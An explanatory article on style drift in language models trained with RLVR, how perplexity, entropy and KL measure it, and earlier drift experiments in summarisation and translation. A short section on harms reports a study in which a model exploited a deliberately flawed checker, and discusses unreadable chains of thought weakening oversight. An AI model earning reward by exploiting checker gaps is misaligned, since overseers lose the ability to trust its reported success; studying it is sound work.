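# Style drift in language models trained by reinforcement learning on correct answers, measured by perplexity

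## What reinforcement learning for correct answers rewards and ignores

Style drift is a change in how a language model writes (its wording, format, length, language or structure), not in whether its answers are right. It can accompany reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training method in which a program checks a model's answers and rewards each correct one. Because the reward depends only on the answer, it does not constrain the surrounding text, and a model may get better at mathematics while also changing how it writes. Researchers sometimes track this change by measuring how probable the new text is under the model as it was before RLVR, reported as perplexity.

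A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampling program draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After "Four pens at 3 dollars each cost", a model might give "12" a probability of 0.8, "twelve" 0.1 and "7" 0.02. Choosing "7" would be an error, while choosing "twelve" over "12" would change only the style. The model represents both choices in the same way, as probabilities that training can raise or lower.

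Pretraining sets these probabilities by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text, and the result is a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows. It shows the model example responses to prompts and raises the probability of each example, token by token. Writing $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the example's token at position $t$ and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, SFT seeks

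$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

RLVR supplies no example text to imitate. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a procedure that kept the objective of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, but replaced the learned model of human preferences with a verification function. For a maths problem the function compares the final answer with a known one; for code it runs tests. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, write the objective as

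$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathbb{1}(y \equiv y^*)\big],$$

the expected share of the model's own responses $y$ that are equivalent to a correct solution $y^*$. Equivalence here can mean no more than reaching the same number. The checkpoint from which RLVR begins, the starting model, is usually an SFT model and in some experiments a base model.

### One step of training

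Most of the experiments on style drift use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm with a learned reward model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) later ran it with rule-based checks. A step begins with a problem, to which the current model writes a group of responses: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. A checker gives each response a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response by comparing it with its group:

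$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. The update raises the probability of each token in its context if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits how much the update can change any one token's probability.

Suppose a model has to calculate the total cost of four pens at 3 dollars each and a notebook at 5 dollars. It writes four responses, and each receives a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

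| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Four pens cost 12 dollars. Adding the notebook at 5 dollars brings the total to 17. | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4·3+5=17 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 支笔 cost 12, 再加 5, so 总共 17. | 1 | +0.58 |
| Four pens cost 7 dollars, and the notebook makes 12. | 0 | −1.73 |

The responses in tidy prose, terse symbols and mixed English and Chinese all receive the same reward and the same advantage. The update pushes the model away from the wrong answer and towards all three right ones, whatever their style. If the fourth response had also been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples more.

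Correct responses with equal advantages can still receive different updates per token, depending on their length. *DeepSeekMath* averages the update over the tokens of each response, so each token in a correct 10-token response gets four times the weight of each token in a correct 40-token response. *DAPO* weights all tokens in the group equally, having found that the older averaging slowed learning from good long responses and failed to suppress gibberish and repetition in bad ones. The choice of averaging can therefore affect response length, which is part of style.

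In practice, training recipes also tend to reward slightly more than correctness. *DeepSeek-R1* describes rewarding its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for correct final answers and, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between designated tags. Neither reward constrained what the model wrote inside the tags.

SFT is different because its loss covers every token of the example. If the tidy prose were the example, a model that preferred "4·3+5=17" would incur a loss on nearly every word, even though its answer was right. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove two theorems about this difference. They study language drift, which includes style drift as well as non-standard grammar and words used with altered meanings. In one of their examples, a small model confuses the price of grooming a dog with the price of the dog. They prove that if the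 SFT loss never rises during training, the model's distance from human language is bounded. If the only requirement is that expected reward never falls, as in their account of RLVR, there is no bound, because the chain of thought (the reasoning text before the answer) can change without limit while the answers stay as good. The theorems concern how much drift training permits, and Sullivan and Koller point out that a particular SFT run may drift further than a particular RLVR run.

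### How style moves without a reward for it

Training can change a model's style most simply when a style accompanies correct answers. If terse working avoids slips on some class of problem, terse responses are more common among the correct ones, and the update makes terseness more probable along with whatever prevented the slips. *Select and Improve* (2026) produced this effect in a controlled setting, using models that could reason in more than one direction and training sets that mixed evaluation and inversion problems. Evaluation problems made up 50, 75 or 90 percent of the training set. In each case, accuracy became nearly perfect and the share of forward-style reasoning came to match the share of evaluation problems, because the model had learned which style worked on which problem. A researcher who saw only the overall count of styles might have concluded that training favoured forward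 reasoning regardless of the problem.

*Echo Chamber* (2025) found a more obvious case of this in models pretrained from scratch on mixtures of maths datasets. Within the first pass over the RL data, the models shifted to writing almost entirely in the format of one dataset. Accuracy rose most at the same time, which is consistent with that format being associated with correct answers, though the timing alone doesn't establish this.

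Style can also change because training changes the same parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, for every task, so learning one task alters the text a model writes for another. In *JudgeRLVR* (2026), Duo, Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge whether other solutions were correct, rewarding only the verdict. When the model then solved problems itself, its responses had shrunk from about 12,000 tokens to 7,900 on a set of graduate-level science questions and grown from 33,800 to 35,800 on a hard maths benchmark, although the reward had never depended on solution length. An earlier style can also return this way. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a small Qwen model that had learned long-form maths reasoning by SFT returned to its pre-SFT output patterns after about 100 steps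 of RL. The paper infers that SFT had switched the style temporarily without erasing the earlier one.

Chance can also shift a model's style. A group of 16 responses is a small sample, and if the correct ones in a few early groups lean towards one phrasing, the update makes that phrasing more likely to appear in later groups, where it can be reinforced again. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of narrowing to the objective of maximising expected reward itself. Clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability, can add to the narrowing because it gives common phrasings more room to grow in a single update than rare ones. *DAPO* gives an example using the usual limit, an increase of at most a fifth. A token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08, which has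 no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

### The usual restraint and its removal

The standard way to limit all this movement is a penalty on distance from a frozen reference model, usually the starting model. The distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, whose value depends on the order of the two. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, gives the usual form: training maximises

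$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the divergence, one samples text from the model in training and averages how much more probable that model finds it, in logarithms, than the reference model does. The penalty grows when the model writes text that the reference model would rarely have written.

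The objective has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative for each response to zero, which gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward, so two responses with equal rewards keep their starting ratio. Suppose the reference model answers the pen problem correctly in tidy prose 30 percent of the time, in terse symbols 8 percent and in mixed languages 2 percent, and is wrong the other 60 percent. With a small $\beta$, the wrong answers almost disappear, and the three correct styles rise to about 75, 20 and 5 percent. Their ratio is still 15 to 4 to 1, but mixed-language text is two and a half times as common as before, so a reader would notice more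 of it even under this ideal solution.

Real training does not reach that solution because it works from finite samples, stops early, and changes many responses at once through shared parameters. The penalty can also be weak, and its reference model can change during training. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty coefficient at 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* set it at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. Over the run's 10,400 steps, the penalty therefore kept the model close to its recent versions and only indirectly close to its starting point.

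Many recent recipes leave the penalty out. *DAPO* argues that it is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of thought has to move far from its starting distribution anyway. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it, and Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi K2 and K3 models among those trained without it. In his own group's recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version left it out. He also notes that a model learning from its own samples tends to stay fairly close to where it began even without a penalty, so removing the penalty does not necessarily cause drift.

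### Which changes do harm

Style drift can be harmless, as when a model starts writing "so" instead of "therefore". The literature on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) describes three kinds of harm, and evidence of one does little to show whether the others occur.

Reinforcement learning for correct answers can produce text that people cannot follow. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. This matters where people rely on the chain of thought to check what a model is doing, and Sullivan and Koller treat the loss of that check as the main danger. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, share the worry but caution against treating every departure from the starting model as a defect. Earlier token-level work attributes part of RLVR's gains to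 the positions where the trained model departs furthest, so suppressing all departures could also suppress those gains.

Training can also harm a model by reducing the variety of its responses or weakening its earlier abilities, even when its prose remains readable. *DAPO* found in its first runs that the responses in some groups had become nearly identical, which leaves the model with little to explore. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists side effects including worse calibration (confidence that no longer matches accuracy), less willingness to decline a question, and weaker adherence to instructions.

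Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task. It depends on a gap in the checker, such as a set of tests that a program can pass without solving the problem. Damani and colleagues built a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, and a model trained with plain RLVR learned to exploit the flaw. The writing of a model that hacks its reward may look ordinary too.

### The question about perplexity

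Results from Duo and colleagues give reason to doubt that rising perplexity under the starting model is a sign of harm. They used their SFT model to score ten outputs at each training step. Average perplexity stayed flat under plain RLVR but rose noticeably while the model was learning to judge, which they interpreted as a shift in style. After a further stage of ordinary RLVR, the model that had learned to judge averaged 79.8 percent on five maths benchmarks, against 76.1 for plain RLVR, and used about 14,800 tokens per response, against 23,400. However, the rise in perplexity may not reflect a change in how the model writes solutions, because a critique of someone else's solution is a different sort of text from a solution, and the paper does not specify which of the two was scored during the judging stage.

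The flat perplexity curve does not rule out a loss of ability elsewhere, either. Plain RLVR gained 2.1 points over the SFT model on the maths benchmarks, but its average on five benchmarks outside mathematics fell from 74.5 to 73.7 while its perplexity stayed flat. That drop is small and may be noise.

Falling perplexity can also accompany a loss of variety. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that RLVR produced responses to which the base model assigned increasingly high probability, while the varied solutions the model had originally written became less likely. *SAGE* (2026) accordingly treats a larger share of high-perplexity responses as evidence that training has preserved unusual lines of reasoning. Studies can therefore interpret the same change in perplexity as either a warning or an achievement. Whether steady perplexity is reassuring or rising perplexity is alarming depends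 on what the perplexity score measures and which of these harms a study has checked for separately.

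## How perplexity under the starting model measures change

Perplexity summarises how well a model predicts a text that already exists. The model doing the predicting, the scorer, writes nothing. It reads the text from the beginning and, at each position, gives a probability to the token that actually came next. For a problem $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define the perplexity under a scorer $m$ as

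$$\mathrm{PPL}_m(y \mid x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

The surprise of a token is its negative log-probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. In the pen problem, where the model gave "12" a probability of 0.8, "twelve" 0.1 and "7" 0.02, the surprises are 0.22, 2.30 and 3.91 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over the response's tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the scorer gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 3 means that the average surprise was the same as if it had given every token a probability of one third.

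Suppose a starting model introduces its final answer with "so" half the time, "therefore" 30 percent of the time and "hence" 20 percent. If it scores its own choices, its average surprise is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.03 nats, and its perplexity is $e^{1.03}$, or about 2.80. Even an unchanged model therefore has a perplexity well above 1, because it spreads probability over several possible words.

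### Which model writes and which model scores

To measure style drift, a researcher samples responses from the RL-trained model on a fixed set of problems. The frozen starting model then assigns a probability to each token in those responses, given the problem. The starting model also generates and scores its own responses to the same problems. Drift is measured by the gap between the two perplexities, because the raw value depends heavily on the problems. Algebra, for example, tends to have lower perplexity than a story because it has fewer plausible next tokens.

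Yue and colleagues followed this procedure on a small scale. They picked two problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, sampled 16 responses to each from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and 16 from its RLVR-trained version, and scored them all with the base model. They also scored eight responses by OpenAI's o1, which shows how the base model rates competent text that neither model wrote. They compared whole distributions of scores, which can reveal patterns that an average would hide, such as a trained model that writes mostly ordinary responses and a few very strange ones.

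The reverse measurement keeps the starting model's responses fixed and scores them with the RL-trained model at each checkpoint. This is the SFT loss from the previous section, with the starting model's responses as the examples. It shows how likely the trained model still is to produce those responses, and it can move in the opposite direction from perplexity under the starting model. If training shifts the choice among "so", "therefore" and "hence" to 90, 7 and 3 percent, the perplexity of the trained model's outputs under the starting model falls from 2.80 to 2.13, while the perplexity of the starting model's outputs under the trained model rises from 2.80 to 4.72. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* found this pattern during RLVR.

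The two directions are easy to confuse because the same PPL symbol can stand for either one. Yue and colleagues use the subscript for the model that scores the text, while *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* uses it for the model that wrote the text.

The trained model can also score human text. A rise in its perplexity on that text would suggest that the model has become worse at predicting ordinary language, but a steady value doesn't mean that it writes ordinary language. Partway through a human essay, the model can use the style of the earlier text to predict what comes next, but it may still write in fragments when it solves a maths problem.

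### Perplexity as entropy plus KL divergence

Perplexity under the starting model combines two things that researchers usually want to know separately, namely how varied the trained model's writing is and how far it has moved. The derivation takes a few lines. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the trained model and $\pi_0$ for the starting model, and let the trained model write the response $y$ by sampling at temperature 1. (Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before sampling, and a value of 1 leaves them alone.) Adding and subtracting $\log \pi_\theta$ gives

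$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[-\log \pi_0(y\mid x)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)]}_{\text{entropy } H(\pi_\theta)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)}.$$

The left-hand side is the expected total surprise of a response under the starting model. Dividing everything by the expected number of tokens per response turns it into a token-weighted average, which is the total surprise over all sampled responses divided by the total number of tokens. With $h$ for entropy per token and $k$ for KL per token,

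$$\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\pi_0}(\pi_\theta) = h(\pi_\theta) + k(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The KL term puts the trained model first, as the penalty in the previous section does. Lambert explains the relation in terms of codes in *Q&A 2*, a session of corrections to his course. Entropy is the shortest average message length that any code can achieve for the trained model's text. The left-hand side is the average length when that text is encoded with a code built for the starting model's text. KL is the extra length from using the wrong code, which can't be negative.

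Both terms can also be split by position. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use a theorem that the KL between two models' whole responses equals the sum of the KLs between their next-token distributions, with each position weighted by how often the trained model reaches it. Positions the trained model never reaches contribute nothing, so if it no longer starts answers with a diagram, the KL does not count any change in what it would write after one.

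When the starting model scores its own samples, KL is zero and log perplexity equals its entropy, $h(\pi_0)$. Subtracting this baseline gives the change since training began:

$$\Delta \log \mathrm{PPL} = \big[h(\pi_\theta) - h(\pi_0)\big] + k(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Steady perplexity therefore means that KL has grown by exactly as much as entropy has fallen, and both changes can be large. For example, a trained model might always give the same ordinary response to a given problem, one that the starting model could easily have written. The starting model would assign that response about the same probability as one of its own, so perplexity would barely change even though the trained model's responses to each problem no longer varied.

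If perplexity stays steady, KL per token can't exceed the starting model's entropy per token, because entropy can't fall below zero. That limit still allows a lot of drift. If the starting model's entropy is 0.3 nats per token, KL can reach 300 nats over a 1,000-token response.

A fall in perplexity means that entropy per token has fallen by more than KL has risen, because KL is never negative. A rise is ambiguous, because the trained model's output may have become more varied, moved towards text to which the starting model assigns low probability, or both.

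In the opposite measurement, the trained model scores samples that the starting model wrote at temperature 1. Log perplexity then equals $h(\pi_0)$ plus KL in the other order, $k(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. The entropy term is fixed because the starting model is frozen, so apart from sampling noise, any change in the score comes from KL and the score can't fall below its baseline. It becomes very large if the trained model gives almost no probability to text that the starting model often wrote. Perplexity under the starting model is much less sensitive to such a loss, because the trained model's samples hardly ever include that text.

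### An example with three phrasings

The choice among "so", "therefore" and "hence" is small enough to work out completely. Each row of the table gives a possible result of training, which the starting model scores using its original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| What the trained model writes | Perplexity under the starting model | Entropy (nats) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" 50%, "therefore" 30%, "hence" 20% (no change) | 2.80 | 1.03 | 0 |
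| Always "so" | 2.00 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always "therefore" | 3.33 | 0 | 1.20 |
| "so" 34.1%, "therefore" 65.9% | 2.80 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| "so" 63.3%, "hence" 36.7% | 2.80 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Each a third of the time | 3.22 | 1.10 | 0.07 |

A model that always writes "so" and one that always writes "therefore" have both lost all variety in that word choice. Perplexity under the starting model falls for the first and rises for the second only because the starting model gave "so" a higher probability.

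Three rows have a perplexity of 2.80. In one, nothing has changed. In another, "hence" has disappeared and the share of "therefore" has more than doubled, and in the third, "therefore" has disappeared and the share of "hence" has nearly doubled. The last two models write noticeably differently from the starting model and from each other, but perplexity does not distinguish the three.

The size of a rise in perplexity also doesn't show how far the model has moved. A model that uses each word a third of the time has a perplexity of 3.22, close to the 3.33 of a model that always writes "therefore". But its KL from the starting model is about 17 times smaller, because an even spread is only a slight change from the starting probabilities.

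### What distorts the number

The identity holds for token-weighted averages over samples drawn at temperature 1. Published measurements often don't meet these conditions, and even those that do can change for reasons that have little to do with style.

Response length matters because perplexity depends on the average surprise per token. A 100-token response with an average surprise of 0.5 nats has a perplexity of 1.65. If the trained model writes the same 100 tokens and then adds 100 tokens of routine checking, each with a surprise of 0.02 nats, the average drops to 0.26 nats and the perplexity to 1.30, even though total surprise rises from 50 nats to 52. Similarly, rare but large changes have less effect on perplexity when the response contains more predictable text.

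Repetition and boilerplate are easy ways to produce predictable text. After a model has written a sentence twice, the scoring model will usually assign a third repetition high probability. A response stuck in a loop can therefore have very low perplexity even though any reader would call it broken. The limit on response length affects the result because it determines how long a loop can run. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* allowed 3,072 tokens for its Qwen maths models, and Yue and colleagues allowed 16,384. If the starting model often fails to stop, its baseline perplexity will also be lower, so a trained model that has learned to finish cleanly may seem to have drifted towards less probable text.

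Sampling temperature affects perplexity because it changes the text being scored. Yue and colleagues evaluated their models at a temperature of 0.6 and with a top-p of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens at each position. At 0.6, the starting model in the example would write "so" 61 percent of the time, "therefore" 26 percent and "hence" 13 percent. Scored with the model's ordinary probabilities, this text would have a perplexity of 2.58 instead of 2.80. Comparing a trained model sampled at 0.6 with a baseline sampled at 1 could therefore show a fall in perplexity even if training had not changed the model.

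Using the same low temperature for both models removes that error, but the split into entropy and KL then describes the sharpened text, not the models as trained. In one comparison on competition maths problems, Yue and colleagues report that an RLVR model's output entropy more than doubled, from 0.22 to 0.47, when they raised its temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 to match the base model's entropy.

Sampling from the starting model at a temperature below 1 also weakens the guarantee that the opposite measurement can't fall below its baseline, because the samples over-represent that model's most likely phrasings. A trained model that has only raised the probability of those phrasings may assign the samples a lower perplexity than the starting model does. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* used a temperature of 0.9 to sample responses for a related measurement on its training problems.

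Prompt format matters because the scorer's probabilities depend on everything that comes before the response. Yue and colleagues gave both models the same prompt, without worked examples, to keep the comparison fair. They note that without examples, base models often produce badly formatted or meaningless text. A base model given such a prompt is uncertain how to begin, so its baseline perplexity is high, and part of any later fall may only reflect the trained model having learned how to respond to the prompt. Adding worked examples when scoring can also make previously unlikely text likely. Researchers should therefore give the scorer exactly the same prompt as the trained model.

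Rare but correct content also raises perplexity. A token to which the starting model gives a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 nats to the response's total negative log-probability, whether it is the decisive step of a proof or a nonsense word. If the starting model usually got a problem wrong, the right answer is by definition one it found unlikely, so learning to give that answer can raise perplexity. Spelling an unusual name correctly has the same effect on a smaller scale. A fluent wrong answer that the starting model also favoured will have low perplexity.

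The averaging method can change the result a lot. For example, if one response has 100 tokens with an average surprise of 1 nat and another has 900 tokens with an average surprise of 0.3, pooling all the tokens gives a perplexity of 1.45. Averaging the two responses' log perplexities with equal weight, then exponentiating, gives 1.92. Averaging the perplexities themselves, as the formula in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* does, gives 2.03. Only the pooled figure satisfies the identity. Dividing each response's log-ratio by its length before averaging can even make the KL term negative if the trained model has shifted towards longer responses.

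When SFT came before RLVR, scoring with the SFT model measures only the change since RLVR began, while scoring with the base model also includes the changes from SFT. In the small Qwen model mentioned earlier, RL brought back the output patterns that the model had before SFT. This should lower perplexity under the base model and raise it under the SFT model, so a researcher might report either a fall or a rise from the same run. Yue and colleagues started from base models for maths and instruction-tuned models for code and images, so the word "base" in a perplexity result needs checking against the training recipe.

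### Estimating KL from sampled responses

Nobody can compute the KL between two language models exactly, because it is a sum over every possible response. Written out for $M$ responses from the trained model, the previous section's sampling estimate is

$$\widehat{D}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i) - \log \pi_0(y_i\mid x_i)\big].$$

In *Lecture 10* of his course, Lambert gives a few lines of code for computing the KL divergence between the trained and starting models. The code sums the token log-probabilities of each response under each model, then subtracts. Measuring perplexity under the starting model already provides one set of log-probabilities, and having the trained model score its own text provides the other. Dividing the total difference by the total number of tokens gives KL per token, which is the difference between the two log perplexities.

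The estimate is right on average, but individual samples can be negative even though KL can't. Suppose the model writes "so" 34.1 percent of the time and "therefore" otherwise. Each "so" contributes log(0.341/0.5), or −0.38, and each "therefore" contributes +0.79. The average over many samples approaches 0.39, but a small batch with enough instances of "so" can give a negative estimate.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes an alternative that many training libraries now use. With $r$ for the starting model's probability of a sample divided by the trained model's, the plain estimate is $-\log r$, and his alternative, known as $k_3$, is

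$$k_3 = (r - 1) - \log r.$$

The added term $r-1$ averages zero in theory, so it shouldn't bias the estimate, and it makes every sample's contribution zero or greater. In his tests on pairs of normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for the plain estimate and 1.4 times for $k_3$. At a true KL of 0.5, the two were much closer, at 2 times and 1.7 times.

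$k_3$ can be inaccurate when the two models differ more. For the model that has dropped "hence" altogether, it averages 0.19 instead of the correct 0.39. The added term averages zero only if the trained model can still produce everything the starting model could. The starting model gave "hence" a probability of 0.2, but the word never appears in the trained model's samples, so the term averages −0.2. Real language models rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, but a token that training has made very rare may not appear in a limited sample. If it does appear, $r$ is enormous and the estimate jumps.

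Amini and colleagues saw both problems in GPT-2, a small language model, after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. They trained it on preferences rather than with RLVR, but the task of estimating KL is the same. They gave the model the first few words of 512 reviews and sampled 4,000 continuations of each. With one continuation per prompt, the plain estimate averaged 6.76 nats per response with a standard deviation of 0.16, while $k_3$ averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the lower average of $k_3$ to numerical instability and its wider spread to negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the fine-tuned model wrote rarely.

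Their own method was steadier, with an average of 6.76 and a standard deviation of 0.11. It still samples responses from the trained model, but at each position it compares the two models' full next-token distributions instead of only their probabilities for the sampled token. This removes some of the random variation and guarantees that the estimate isn't negative. It adds little computation because a model must already produce the full distribution to sample from it. Either this method or the plain estimate looks safer than $k_3$ for measuring drift late in a run, when the models may differ greatly.

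All of these estimates depend on where the text came from. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for one implementation of $k_3$, says the estimate of KL is unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the distribution whose log-probabilities the user supplies. Otherwise it doesn't estimate KL in either order. Low-temperature samples scored with ordinary probabilities break this condition, as do samples collected during training from a slightly older version of the model. Amini and colleagues correct for the older samples by reweighting them, but for a drift measurement it is simpler to load a saved checkpoint and draw fresh samples.

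The reference model has to stay fixed as well. If a training run periodically replaces its reference, as *DeepSeek-R1*'s did, the KL in its penalty can stay small while the model moves steadily away from the starting model.

### What a logged run looks like

Lambert shows the KL curve from a public training run of OLMo-2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The run applied GRPO directly to the base model, with no SFT, so the base model is both the starting model and the reference. Over about a million episodes (sampled responses), the reward from the automatic checker rose. The KL from the base model also rose, then fluctuated without settling. The run had no KL penalty, so the KL was measured but didn't limit how far the model moved.

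Lambert calls this a healthy shape. He says practitioners watch the curve mainly because a very large KL usually indicates a bug or a broken model. The rise shows that the model moved away from its starting point as it improved, but it doesn't show what happened to perplexity. If entropy per token fell by as much as KL per token rose, perplexity stayed flat throughout the run. If entropy fell faster than KL rose, the outputs became more and more predictable under the base model even as KL rose.

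A KL summed over each response, as in Lambert's code, also grows when responses get longer, even if the change at each token stays the same. At 0.05 nats per token, the KL is 20 nats for a 400-token response and 40 nats for an 800-token response. A curve that rises and falls could therefore reflect changes in response length.

### Quantities to report together

A perplexity result is much easier to interpret if the study also gives entropy, KL, response length and accuracy for the same checkpoints. With entropy and KL, readers can distinguish a loss of variety from movement away from the starting model. With length, they can convert between per-token and per-response figures and notice when padding has lowered an average. Accuracy indicates whether the model was learning the task while its writing changed, and it is best measured on the same responses that the starting model scores.

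For example, suppose perplexity under the starting model is 1.49 both before and after training. Meanwhile, entropy falls from 0.40 to 0.15 nats per token, KL rises from zero to 0.25 nats per token, average length grows from 800 to 1,200 tokens, and accuracy rises from 60 to 68 percent. The trained model is more accurate and writes longer responses with much less variety, and its average KL from the starting model is 300 nats per response. Perplexity alone would show none of these changes.

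These figures take little extra work to collect. Scoring one set of fresh temperature-1 samples with both models gives perplexity, length and estimates of entropy and KL, and the checker supplies accuracy. If researchers calculate entropy from the full next-token distributions instead of the sampled tokens, they can also check their software, because entropy and KL should then add up to log perplexity within sampling error. A persistent gap would point to a mismatch in temperature, prompt or averaging. Researchers should report those settings in any case and name the checkpoint used for scoring.

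## Earlier experiments on language drift in summarising, translating and describing images

Researchers were using language models to score the outputs of reinforcement learning years before RLVR had a name. *Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (2016) trained a pair of translation models by sending a sentence into a second language and back again. The reward was

$$r = \alpha\, r_1 + (1-\alpha)\, r_2,$$

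where $r_2$ is the log-probability that the return model gives the original sentence, and $r_1$ is a language model's score for the sentence in between. Without $r_1$, the first model could write anything from which the second could recover the original.

The drift experiments that followed used small recurrent networks, a design that has since fallen out of use for large language models, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The experiments are still useful because they compared automatic scores with human readers' judgments or with reference translations.

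### Summaries that scored well and read badly

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to summarise news articles. They scored summaries with ROUGE, a family of formulas that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. After supervised training, the model wrote two summaries of each article, one by sampling and one by always taking the most probable word. The update made the sampled summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE score and less probable if it had the lower one. Another version combined this reward with the supervised loss.

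Five people then rated the summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written which.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L (the reward) | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but its summaries were the hardest to read. Their most common fault was a run of short, broken sentences near the end. For an article about how the racing driver Jenson Button missed the Bahrain Grand Prix, the model's summary ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In 11 races", and seemed to describe Button beating a rival in the race he had missed. That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the supervised model's summary.

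Paulus and colleagues justified the combined loss by arguing that a language model, usually evaluated by perplexity, captures readability better than ROUGE. The human ratings support the combined loss, but they don't test perplexity as a measure of readability. The supervised loss also scores human-written summaries, not the model's own.

### English as a channel between two translators

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) set up a game in which drift was easy to measure. One agent translated a French image caption into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first agent's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German caption. The second agent learned by ordinary supervised training on the German captions. Both had already learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks, so the messages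 between them began as English, but the game did not require them to stay English.

Lee and colleagues tested two additions to the reward. The first was the log-probability of the English message under a separate language model. The second, visual grounding, was a score for how well the message matched the captioned image. They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The language model used for these results was trained on Wikipedia articles.

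| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| First agent frozen, second trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Game reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With language-model term | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With both | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the game reward alone, the German score rose by 8.2 points and the English score fell by more than half. Most of the improvement in German didn't depend on drift, since training only the second agent gained 6.1 points and left the English unchanged. Both additions also improved the German and reduced the damage to the English.

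The drifted English was repetitive and had few grammatical words. One message about an old man looking at a table ended by repeating "table" several times, even though Lee and colleagues had capped each message at the length of the French source to limit repetition. The second agent still produced the German word for "man", although the English message had left it out.

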